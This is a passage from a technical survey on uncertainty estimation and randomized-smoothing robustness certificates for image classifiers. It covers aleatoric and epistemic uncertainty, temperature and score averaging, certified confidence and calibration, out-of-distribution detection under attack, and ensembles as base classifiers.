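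One way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to compute a network's regret, the part of its error that a better model could avoid. Suppose 60% of annotators call an image a cat and 40% call it a dog. The best possible prediction is "cat", which disagrees with 40% of annotators. A network that answers "dog" disagrees with 60%, so its regret is 20 percentage points. Computing regret requires many human labels per image. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about fifty for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

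On CIFAR-10H, Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic scores identified regret (under log loss, which compares whole probability vectors), then compared this ranking with those from other tasks. Its rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.96 with the ranking from error ranking, but only 0.18 with that from near out-of-distribution detection and 0.04 with that from far out-of-distribution detection. The rankings remained similar when the networks were retrained from other random seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the study used one architecture per dataset, and the correlations with out-of-distribution detection were higher on a set of face images, at 0.64 and 0.47. A score's ability to detect unfamiliar images is at best weak evidence that it identifies avoidable errors.

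### Disputes over the aleatoric–epistemic split

Older comparisons often assumed that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty measured what they were meant to measure. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori in which deep ensembles separated the two better than Monte Carlo dropout and two other sampling methods. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested a wider range of estimators on ImageNet and found no pair that separated the two types of uncertainty in practice. According to Paplhám and colleagues, the rank correlation between the two estimates in that benchmark was at least 0.78.

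Paplhám and colleagues doubt that such a correlation proves a method has failed to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If a network makes most of its errors on ambiguous images, the true values of the two rise and fall together, and so will accurate estimates. On CIFAR-10H, the true values had a correlation of 0.87. This is a fair objection to using correlation as a test, but it does not show that any existing method separates the two.

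Some of the entanglement follows from the arithmetic of small ensembles. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) examines which pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values N models can produce. For example, with two labels, an average prediction of (0.95, 0.05) has a total uncertainty of 0.199. With two models, the epistemic part is largest when one predicts (1, 0) and the other (0.9, 0.1), which gives an aleatoric part of 0.163 and an epistemic part of 0.036. With ten models, nine can predict (1, 0) and one (0.5, 0.5), which gives an aleatoric part of 0.069 and an epistemic part of 0.129. The uncertainty of the same average prediction can therefore look mostly aleatoric or mostly epistemic depending on the number of models.

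Christensen and colleagues show that this restriction applies only where the aleatoric part is at most ln 2/N, so it affects larger ensembles less. They prove the exact shape of the boundary for two labels and conjecture it for more than two.

The restriction matters most for large networks because their confident predictions cluster in the affected region. Christensen and colleagues compared networks with between 4 and 41 million weights on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (images of handwritten digits). As size grew, the epistemic share of total uncertainty shrank to about 20%, even though accuracy and out-of-distribution detection improved. The aleatoric score often detected unfamiliar classes better than the epistemic score, the reverse of what the definitions suggest. Christensen and colleagues do not think the arithmetic restriction fully explains these results. Kirsch offers another hypothesis,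 that a large network already averages over many internal subnetworks, which would leave less disagreement between ensemble members.

Other critics question mutual information as a measure. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* lists three properties that it lacks, two of which can be shown with just two labels. Complete ignorance about a probability seems to mean that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which gives a mutual information of about 0.19. If half the models predict (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), it is 0.69, so complete ignorance does not get the highest value. Mutual information also changes when the models' predictions shift together. Predictions of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) give 0.02, but (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), which are the same distance apart, give 0.07. The variance between models is 0.01 in both cases.

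*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) replies that the sensitivity to position comes from the choice of loss. Mutual information corresponds to logarithmic loss, under which a difference of 0.2 in probability matters more near certainty than near an even split. On this view, mutual information is a sound measure as long as logarithmic loss suits the application.

Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. It is usually defined as the part of the uncertainty that more data could remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects this definition and claims that ordinary training destroys the epistemic signal of an ensemble. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, and that this estimate can be far off. It recommends deriving each uncertainty measure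 from the decision at hand and the loss from getting it wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg observe that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model, since variation that appears random with few input features may be predictable with more.

Paplhám and colleagues tested whether separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are useful in practice. They proved that when a classifier must limit both its total error and its regret, the best rule rejects inputs by a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties. On most of their datasets, total error and regret put the inputs in nearly the same order, so one score was almost enough. On two datasets where the orders clearly differed, photographs of pigs and of trees, they gave each method the best possible weights for its two estimates. For the median method, the weighted sum came only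 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than the better of the two estimates alone.

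## How an uncertainty estimate could enter a certificate

At a given noise level, the base classifier affects the certified radius R only through how often it predicts each label on noisy copies of the input. An uncertainty estimate can therefore change R only if it changes some of those predicted labels, and several common estimates don't change any of them.

### Why temperature scaling leaves the radius unchanged

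Temperature scaling never changes the label that a network returns for a noisy copy, so the vote count, the lower bound on p_A and the certified radius R stay the same. The scaling that corrected the overconfidence of Guo and colleagues' ResNet would not have changed the certified radius of any image. Computing a score alongside the label, such as the entropy or the margin, does not change the radius either. An ensemble can change it, because averaging several networks can change which label scores highest.

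Suppose that the certifier records both the label and an uncertainty score for every noisy copy. However accurate the scores are, they cannot rule out the worst case in the proof by Cohen and colleagues unless one also knows how they vary from place to place. That worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary, which returns label A on one side and the runner-up on the other. Because the record does not include where the high and low scores lie, one can spread them over the two sides in any pattern and obtain a flat-boundary classifier that matches the record exactly. Its smoothed version still changes its label just beyond R.

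### Averaging scores instead of counting votes

The smoothed classifier can also average the softmax scores over the noisy copies and return the label with the highest average. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, call this soft randomized smoothing. They prove that the familiar formula still holds, with the average scores s_A and s_B of the top two labels in place of the vote shares:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B))

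By the general result of Levine et al. and Salman et al., a perturbation δ can lower Φ⁻¹(s_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(s_B) by at most the same amount. The gap between them therefore stays positive while ‖δ‖ < R. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) uses the same argument to relate smoothing to networks whose architecture limits how fast their output changes. In smoothing, the limit comes from averaging over noise and depends only on σ.

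Temperature affects the radius when scores are averaged. In an example with two labels and σ = 0.5, the network favours label A on 90% of the noisy copies of an input. It is equally confident on every copy, whichever label it favours.

| Score for the favoured label | Score for the other label | Average for A | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a vote) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

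The average in the second row is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. A temperature of about 2.1 lowers scores of 0.95 to 0.8. If the network was overconfident and this temperature corrected it, the correction reduced the certified radius by 40%.

The classifier may be no less robust than before. If the network gives the same pair of scores everywhere, the average for A exceeds one half exactly where A wins more than half of the votes, so all three smoothed classifiers assign each input the same label. The radius shrinks only because the formula allows for any score between 0 and 1. Someone who knew that the scores always lie between 0.2 and 0.8 could rescale that range to run from 0 to 1. The average of 0.74 would become (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, and R would be 0.64 again.

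Scores can also give a larger radius than votes if the network is less confident on the copies where it departs from the majority. Suppose the network favours A on 60% of copies with a score of 0.99, and B on the other 40% with a score of only 0.55. Votes give an R of 0.13. The average score for A is 0.77, which gives an R of 0.38. If the confidences are swapped, so that the network is more confident on the minority of copies, the smoothed classifier returns B instead. The result depends on how confidence differs between noisy copies, which is closer to error ranking than to calibration.

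In practice, certifying with votes has usually worked better than certifying with averaged scores. Zhai and colleagues certified nine CIFAR-10 models both ways, and votes consistently gave larger radii. They therefore certified with votes and used averaged scores only in training, where they needed a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights.

Part of the difference is statistical. The Clopper–Pearson bound works for counts but not for averages of scores. For those, Zhai and colleagues used the empirical Bernstein bound, which subtracts

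√(2S² ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1))

from the average of n samples with variance S². Suppose that all 10,000 samples agree completely, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The variance is zero, but the second term remains, and the largest possible radius is about 0.73 instead of the 0.80 that Clopper–Pearson allows.

Softer scores vary less from copy to copy, so the first term is smaller for them. With 10,000 samples in the two-label example, the bound subtracts about 0.013 from the vote share of 0.90 and about 0.009 from the softest average, 0.74. That difference of about 0.004 is tiny compared with the 0.16 drop from the vote share to the average, but the balance between the two effects differs from input to input. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, choose the temperature separately for each input. They use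 a pilot sample to try 50 temperatures between 0.01 and 50, with softmax scores, votes, or sparsemax, a variant of softmax that gives unlikely labels a score of exactly zero. They keep the combination with the largest radius and certify it on a fresh sample.

With the models of Carlini and colleagues, the method raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.3% to 60.2% at radius 0.5 and from 29.9% to 32.4% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet, the gains at the same radii were 0.3 and 2.3 points. The method also replaces the Clopper–Pearson bound, so temperature is not the only possible cause of these gains. It chooses the temperature based on the size of the radius, without considering whether the resulting scores match observed accuracy.

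The theorem applies only to a smoothed classifier with one fixed temperature. The procedure may choose a different temperature for a perturbed input, which would give a different smoothed classifier that the certified radius does not cover.

### Certificates that use more than the vote count

Cohen's bound is tight, so certifying a larger radius from the same votes and noise level requires more information about f. (Using a finite sample reduces the certified radius, and better statistical methods can recover part of that loss.) Two lines of work have tried to add information, one using gradients and the other using limits on how fast the network's scores can change.

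The gradient comes from the same noisy copies. If A wins mostly on copies to one side of x, its share drops quickly when the input moves to the other side. The correlation between the noise and the label therefore gives the gradient of A's share at x:

∇p_A(x) = E[(ε/σ²) · 1[f(x + ε) = A]]

In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) look for the worst classifier that matches both p_A and this gradient. The flat-boundary classifier in Cohen's proof has the largest gradient possible for its p_A, so a smaller measured gradient rules it out. The resulting l2 radius is never smaller than Cohen's and equals it only when the classifier is linear.

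How much can this add? The best case is a gradient of zero. The worst remaining classifier then returns A inside a band centred on x and another label on both sides of it. For σ = 0.5, solving for the shift at which A's share falls to one half gives these radii:

| p_A | R from votes alone | R with a gradient of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.29 |

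The relative gain is large for close votes and small for lopsided ones, which already have large radii. Real gradients are rarely zero, and Mohapatra and colleagues found only marginal l2 improvements in tests on Cohen's CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. The gains were larger for l1 distance and for perturbations of the red channel alone.

Estimating the gradient also takes many samples. The whole vector would require about 10 billion for one CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for one ImageNet image. The l2 radius needs only the gradient's length, but the experiments still used 200,000 samples per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that knowing every higher derivative as well would determine the exact region in which A keeps more than half of the votes, but their estimators stop at the first derivative.

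The other line of work uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of distance. This approach needs scores, because votes jump from 0 to 1 at a boundary and have no such limit. The worst case is then a ramp of width 1/L instead of a sudden step at a flat boundary. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) derives a radius from this and illustrates it with L = 4 and σ = 0.12. The ramp is then 0.25 wide, about twice the noise level, and the radius grows substantially at low confidence. The gain shrinks when the noise is wide compared with the ramp, and it disappears as the top score approaches 1.

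It is hard to find a value of L that is both small and proven. For an ordinary network, multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a proven value, but for a ResNet-110 trained with σ = 0.5 this is about 9.7 billion, which is too large to be useful. A search for the steepest change near test inputs gave about 19, but such a search can miss a steeper direction, so its result is not a proven limit. Delattre and colleagues used estimates of this kind in their CIFAR-10 experiment, and the adjusted figures came closer to the network's measured accuracy under attack. They present these figures as a partial explanation of why smoothed classifiers withstand attacks beyond their certified radius, and do not claim a guarantee.

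Some architectures limit L by design, which makes a real guarantee possible. In the 2023 paper, Delattre and colleagues prove that combining this limit with the limit from smoothing can increase the radius by up to about 26% over the better of the two alone. On a CIFAR-10 network with L = 5, the combination certified 39.1% of images at radius 0.25, against 28.2% with the smoothing limit alone and 27.2% with the architecture's limit alone. However, all three figures come from a formula that is linear in the gap between the top two scores and lacks the Φ⁻¹ of Cohen's theorem. In the comparison in *MACER*, an ordinary network trained with noise augmentation certifies about 60% at the same radius using Cohen's formula. The experiment is therefore evidence that the two limits reinforce each other, but not that combining them improves on standard smoothing.

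Gradients and Lipschitz constants describe how the output changes with the input. A list of uncertainty scores lacks this information. Among the uncertainty methods, SNGP comes closest to providing it, through its spectral normalization.

The 2025 paper also addresses the statistical waste. Bounding each label separately avoids the shortcut of giving all remaining votes to one rival, but on ImageNet it splits the permitted error rate α among a thousand labels. Delattre and colleagues pool the rare labels, typically leaving three to five groups. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, pooling performed nearly as well as the shortcut at small radii and kept much of the advantage of separate bounds at large radii.

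### The routes researchers have tried

Three ways of using uncertainty could enlarge the original radius, because they change the votes or the noise level:

- Change the votes: use an ensemble as the base classifier, so that averaging several networks corrects some of the labels they return under noise.
- Change training: reward the base classifier for confident or stable predictions on noisy copies, as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) does for stability.
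- Choose the model or the noise level: let an uncertainty score decide which network, or which σ, handles each input.

The other routes change what the certificate covers or how one computes it:

- Certify the score: prove a lower limit on the confidence itself within a given distance, as in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020).
- Add a rejection label: let the base classifier return "reject" for a noisy copy with a high uncertainty score, and count that answer as a vote.
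- Replace sampling: calculate the vote shares from an approximate distribution of the network's outputs instead of running thousands of noisy copies.
- Output a set: return several labels, with a stated probability that the true one is among them even after an attack.

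## Certifying the confidence score itself

Certificates based on votes do not account for how confident the base classifier is. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine, Feizi and Goldstein instead prove that the smoothed confidence score of the predicted label stays above a chosen threshold under every perturbation up to a given size.

They first checked whether the certified radius could itself serve as a confidence score. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using Cohen and colleagues' classifiers with σ = 0.25, the radius had very little correlation with the softmax score. Some CIFAR-10 images had high scores and small radii, while many ImageNet images had low scores and large radii. (ImageNet scores may be lower simply because a thousand labels share the probability.)

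Kumar and colleagues conclude that the radius does not capture epistemic uncertainty, though a single softmax score cannot isolate it either. They also acknowledge that their method does not improve calibration, and its certificate guarantees that an overconfident network will stay overconfident.

### Average score and margin

The method averages softmax scores over the noise ε instead of counting votes. Let h_A(x) be the score that the base classifier gives label A on input x. The first measure of confidence is the average score, E[h_A(x + ε)]. Since the scores of all labels sum to 1, an average score above one half guarantees that A is the predicted label.

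The second measure is the margin, A's lead over its strongest rival:

m_A(x) = h_A(x) − max_{j≠A} h_j(x)

The margin is A's score minus the highest rival score, so it is negative wherever a rival leads. Its average over the noise is never larger than the gap between A's average score and that of any other label, so a positive average margin also guarantees the label. Suppose A scores 0.4 on every noisy copy and no rival scores more than 0.1. The average margin is then at least 0.3, which guarantees the label even though A's average score is below one half and too low to guarantee it alone.

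### From the mean to the whole distribution

For someone who knows only A's average score s, the worst case is again Cohen's flat-boundary classifier, with scores of 1 and 0 on its two sides. The guaranteed average after a perturbation δ is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ‖δ‖/σ).

If class A scores 0.55 on every noisy copy and σ = 0.25, this bound falls below one half at a distance of only 0.03. But the worst case behind the bound requires every score to be 0 or 1, so it can't occur here.

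To use this information, Kumar and colleagues treat each score level as a separate vote. For a level t, let p_t be the share of noisy copies on which A scores at least t. "At least t" is a yes-or-no property, so Cohen's argument applies to it, and after the perturbation the share is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_t) − ‖δ‖/σ). The average of a score between 0 and 1 is the area under the curve of p_t as t goes from 0 to 1. With levels t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ, adding up the layers gives a guaranteed average of

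t₁ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ) + Σ_{j≥2} (t_j − t_{j−1}) Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_j) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where p_j is the share at level t_j. The worst classifier is now a staircase, whose score for A falls in steps along the direction of δ. All its edges are parallel, so one classifier reaches the worst case at every level at once, and nobody can improve the bound from these shares alone.

Suppose two networks with σ = 0.5 both give A an average score of 0.8. One has a narrow spread of scores, giving A 0.9 on half of the noisy copies and 0.7 on the other half. The other has a wide spread, giving A 0.95 on 80% of the copies and 0.2 on the rest. The mean-only bound is the same for both.

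| Size of the perturbation | Mean only | Wide distribution | Narrow distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.70 |

The row for 0.5 corresponds to a shift of one noise level. The narrow network gives A at least 0.7 on every copy, so the layer up to 0.7 does not shrink. The layer from 0.7 to 0.9 covers half of the copies, and its share can fall to Φ(0 − 1) ≈ 0.16. The guaranteed average is therefore 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.16 ≈ 0.73. For the wide network, the upper layer can shrink from 80% to 44% of the copies, which gives a guaranteed average of 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.44 ≈ 0.53, while the mean-only bound is below one half.

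### Bounding the distribution from samples

The shares p_t have to come from a finite sample. Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far any share in a sample of m copies can lie from its true value. With probability 1 − α, every level t is within

√(ln(2/α)/(2m))

of the truth at the same time. For 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, this allowance is about 0.006. Because it covers all levels at once, they can choose the levels after seeing the sample, and they place them so that equally many scores fall between each pair. The bound only falls as the perturbation grows, so a binary search finds the largest radius at which it still exceeds the threshold.

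The allowance for sampling error reduces the radius most when the network's scores are most consistent. If A is known to score exactly 0.55 on every noisy copy, the average can never fall, and the radius is infinite. With only 100,000 samples, 0.6% of the noise cloud might have a score of zero, and at σ = 0.25 the average is guaranteed to stay above one half only within a radius of about 0.29. Even if every sampled score were 1, this radius could not exceed about 0.63. The vote certificate reaches 0.95 with the same number of samples because the Clopper–Pearson bound is much tighter near 1.

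### Whether the label's radius grows

Kumar and colleagues compared the two bounds on Cohen's CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, with 100,000 samples and noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5. For each confidence threshold, they plotted certified accuracy against radius. The distribution bound certified significantly more images than the mean-only bound, for example at radius 0.25. They published only curves, so the gain is hard to state exactly. Certifying that the margin stays above zero gave slightly higher certified accuracy than certifying the average score.

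The mean-only baseline also needs an allowance for sampling error, and a loose one could have exaggerated the new method's advantage. A check on CIFAR-10 therefore used the sample average itself as the baseline, with no allowance. Even this baseline, which is more generous than any valid one could be, mostly stayed below the distribution bound.

From these results they claim that extra information about the base classifier can strengthen the guarantees of the smoothed classifier. The guarantee that improves is the lower limit on the average score. The label's radius is a separate matter, because their baseline is the mean-only bound and not the vote certificate. The two example networks show that the comparison with votes can go either way. With σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and 100,000 samples, the radii within which A is guaranteed to remain the label are as follows (counting 0.2 as a lost vote):

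| Network | Mean score only | Score distribution | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (0.9 or 0.7) | 0.41 | 0.98 | 1.91 |
| Wide (0.95 or 0.2) | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The narrow network votes for A on every copy, so its vote certificate is almost twice as large. For the wide network, the score distribution gives the larger radius, because A keeps a score of 0.2 even on the copies where it loses the vote. This is consistent with Cohen's result that no larger radius follows from the votes, because the 0.51 radius is for a different smoothed classifier, which averages scores. The vote-counting classifier is still certified only to 0.41. Extra information therefore enlarges the label's radius for score averaging, but how often that radius also exceeds the vote certificate on real images remains open.

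*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks that predict a number. It bounds the worst-case shift of the smoothed output from summary statistics such as the mean and variance under noise. Where outputs have no fixed range, the mean alone gives no bound, since a few extreme values could move the average anywhere. With the variance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the shift to

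(standard deviation of the output) × √(exp(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1).

For a perturbation of one noise level, this guarantees an average score of 0.67 for the narrow network, compared with 0.73 from the full distribution. For the wide network, it guarantees 0.41, compared with 0.53. The variance captures only part of the information in the distribution, and for scores with a known range, this bound can be weaker than the mean-only bound.

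### Certified calibration

This work and the work that follows use smoothing to protect an uncertainty score from an attacker, rather than using uncertainty to enlarge a certificate.

Confidence scores need protection because an attack can damage their calibration without changing the predicted labels, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal it. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) altered ImageNet images by at most 2 of 255 grey levels per colour value, without changing any predicted label. One such attack raised a ResNet-50's expected calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%. Adversarial training reduced the damage, but an adversarially trained network's calibration error still rose from 9.0% to 13.5% under an attack on its confidence in the predicted label.

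Emde and colleagues combine two certificates, Cohen's for the label and Kumar's for the confidence. For each image whose label they can certify at a given radius, the confidence must stay within an interval [l, u] under any perturbation within that radius. They then ask how badly calibrated the predictions overall could become if an attacker perturbed every image.

The Brier score here is the mean squared difference between each confidence and its target, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The attacker cannot change which predictions are correct, so the worst attack lowers the confidence of correct predictions to l and raises that of wrong ones to u. The bound is therefore the mean over all predictions of a term that equals (1 − l)² for correct predictions and u² for wrong ones.

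The expected calibration error is harder to certify, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose one prediction is correct, with its confidence certified to lie between 0.60 and 0.80, and another is wrong, with its confidence between 0.50 and 0.62. The worst attack on the Brier score sets these confidences to 0.60 and 0.62. If bins are 0.1 wide, both fall in the same bin, where the accuracy is 0.5 and the mean confidence is 0.61, so the calibration error is only 0.11. Lowering the wrong prediction's confidence to 0.59 moves it into the bin below, so the errors no longer cancel and the calibration error rises to (0.40 + 0.59)/2 ≈ 0.50.

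Finding the worst case therefore means deciding which bin each prediction should go in. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with both yes-or-no and continuous variables, and solve it approximately. Their solver found calibration errors up to 0.2 higher than a gradient-based search did. But an approximate solver can miss the worst case, so the result, which they call the approximate certified calibration error, is an estimate and not a proven upper limit. Only the Brier bound is a strict guarantee, apart from the sampling error.

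They also used such attacks in training, fine-tuning adversarially trained smoothed classifiers for ten epochs on images perturbed to worsen either the Brier score or the calibration error. The table gives the lowest approximate certified calibration error on CIFAR-10, in per cent, among models within three points of the highest certified accuracy at each radius.

| Training | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 |
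|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 10.9 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuned on Brier attacks | 10.0 | 27.1 | 41.3 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned on calibration-error attacks | 10.1 | 27.2 | 42.2 | 47.1 |

The gains are small at small radii and reach 8 to 9 points at larger ones. Emde and colleagues fine-tuned each starting model with sixteen combinations of settings, which gave the new methods more chances to produce a good result. But they report that further fine-tuning with ordinary adversarial training could not match the new methods. On ImageNet the effect was only 1–2%.

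Even after fine-tuning, confidence could be off by more than 40 percentage points on average at radius 0.5, which is too much for the score to be useful to anyone who expects attacks of that size. This bound may overstate the error, since it allows every confidence score to take any value in its interval, even one that no real perturbation could produce.

A confidence certificate, like a label certificate, does not show that the input was clean. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) applied Kumar's method to 100 CIFAR-100 images before and after attacks that lowered or raised a ResNet-50's confidence without changing its labels. Average certified accuracy was 74% on the original images, 76% after the attack that raised confidence, and 59% after the attack that lowered it. The sample is small, but the 15-point drop suggests that an attack on confidence alone can reduce a smoothed classifier's certified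 accuracy.

### Protecting scores for unfamiliar inputs

An attacker can fool out-of-distribution detection by making an unfamiliar input look familiar or a familiar one look unfamiliar. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tried both attacks on four Dirichlet-based networks. They used differential entropy as the uncertainty score, which is high when the Dirichlet distribution is wide. The networks had to tell CIFAR-10 images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Attacks of radius 0.5 on the house numbers reduced the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect detector, from 82% to 23% for one network and from 83% to 21% for another.

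To certify the detector, they set a threshold on the entropy and treated "familiar" and "unfamiliar" as two labels. Cohen's procedure then applies unchanged. The table shows the percentage of images each network identified correctly with a certificate at σ = 0.5, and the mean certified radius in brackets.

| Network | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | SVHN, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, noise-augmented | SVHN, noise-augmented |
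|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 100.0 (1.47) | 0.0 | 89.3 (0.73) | 38.7 (0.22) |
| PostNet | 0.0 | 100.0 (1.37) | 65.3 (0.86) | 73.2 (0.63) |
| DDNet | 53.0 (0.32) | 77.6 (0.58) | 80.5 (0.90) | 45.1 (0.33) |
| EvNet | 13.1 (0.14) | 94.3 (0.59) | 63.9 (0.98) | 85.6 (0.81) |

With ordinary training, PriorNet labeled everything familiar and PostNet labeled everything unfamiliar. Both therefore had large certified radii, much like Cullen and colleagues' constant classifier. PostNet's wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had a mean certified radius of 1.30. The uniform labels probably arise because noise shifts the entropy of all inputs in the same direction, past a threshold that suited clean images. Noise-augmented training made three of the networks more balanced at this noise level, but PriorNet still certified far fewer house numbers than CIFAR-10 images. At σ = 0.1 and 0.2, PriorNet with the same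 training had the opposite problem and certified almost no CIFAR-10 images as familiar. No combination of network and training did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar images.

The 2021 version of *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* uses median smoothing, which replaces a score with its median over noisy copies of the input. It reports that median smoothing significantly increases robustness, while adversarial training has only a minor effect. The method requires no threshold or fixed score range. If the input shifts by one standard deviation of the noise, the new median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the scores around the original input, because Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. Scores that vary little under noise therefore get a narrow guaranteed range, as in Kumar's method.

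An attacker who wants an unfamiliar input to pass as familiar must raise the classifier's confidence, so the defender needs an upper bound on that confidence. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) provides one within an l2 distance of the input by placing a denoiser in front of a standard classifier, with no special training. Under the mean-only bound, for example, an average confidence of 0.3 can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.3) + 0.5) ≈ 0.49 after a shift of half the noise level. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) uses bounds on scores to keep the label sets from conformal prediction valid under attack.

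The spread of the scores can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, found that detection scores vary more under noise for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. Their method, ROSS, computes the median score and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of the scores from their median. It raises the final score of inputs with a high median and a low deviation. It doesn't do this for inputs with a low median, because some very unfamiliar inputs have low but stable scores. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the median alone had an average AUROC of 83.7% over six unfamiliar datasets, and the deviation alone had 70.5%.

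Under attack, ROSS outperformed earlier detectors by up to 40 AUROC points. Stoica and colleagues credit this partly to ROSS computing its score without gradients, but that is a weak reason for confidence, since an attacker can still compute gradients through the noisy copies. The evidence for ROSS's robustness comes from attacks, not from a proof. The guarantee for the median does not by itself extend to the combined score, because ROSS divides by the deviation, and when the deviation is close to zero, a small change in it can change the score greatly.

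## Ensembles as the base classifier

Cohen's theorem holds for any base classifier, including an ensemble, so one can average several networks before the vote without changing the certification procedure. Horváth, Müller and colleagues did this with deep ensembles in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021). For each noisy copy of the input, they average the networks' logits, and the label with the highest average gets that copy's vote. Such ensembles are valued as uncertainty estimators for how their members disagree, but this method uses only the average of their logits.

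### Why averaging wins more votes

Take the gap between the logit of the winning label A and that of its strongest rival. It varies from one noisy copy to the next. Suppose that it follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. A wins a copy whenever the gap is positive, so

p_A = Φ(m/s), and R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = σm/s.

The radius grows when the gap is larger on average or varies less under noise. Now take k networks whose gaps all have mean m and standard deviation s, with a correlation of c between any two. Averaging leaves the mean at m and multiplies the variance by

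(1 + c(k − 1))/k,

so the radius grows by a factor of √(k/(1 + c(k − 1))). If the networks reacted to the noise independently (c = 0), ten of them would more than triple the radius. If they reacted identically (c = 1), the radius would not change. For m = s = 1, c = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the results are:

| Networks | Variance of the gap | p_A | R | Gain in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.50 | – |
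| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 40% |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |

The variance cannot fall below c, because averaging does not remove the networks' shared reactions to the noise. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the first few networks. Horváth and colleagues found the same pattern with small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, where the average certified radius was 0.434 for one network, 0.486 for three, 0.500 for five, 0.510 for ten and 0.517 for fifty.

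Their own, more detailed model covers all rival labels and splits the variance into a part due to the noise and a part due to random differences between training runs. Once the networks are trained, only the noise part varies between noisy copies of the input and affects the vote. Averaging over training runs also makes the mean gap depend less on the randomness of any single run.

In a test of fifty networks on a hundred images, with a thousand noisy copies of each image, the model fitted very well at σ = 0.25 and less closely at σ = 1.0, where the networks' outputs no longer change in proportion to the noise. For one image, it predicted that going from one network to fifty would raise the expected radius by 191%, while drawing fifty times as many samples from a single network would raise it by only 28%. The ensemble helps more because it increases p_A itself, while extra samples only tighten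 the estimate of p_A.

If the typical network favours the wrong label, averaging makes the ensemble favour it more consistently. With a mean gap of −1 for the true label, the same calculation gives the wrong label a 35% larger radius. Neither certified accuracy nor the average certified radius would show this increase, since a misclassified image contributes zero to both.

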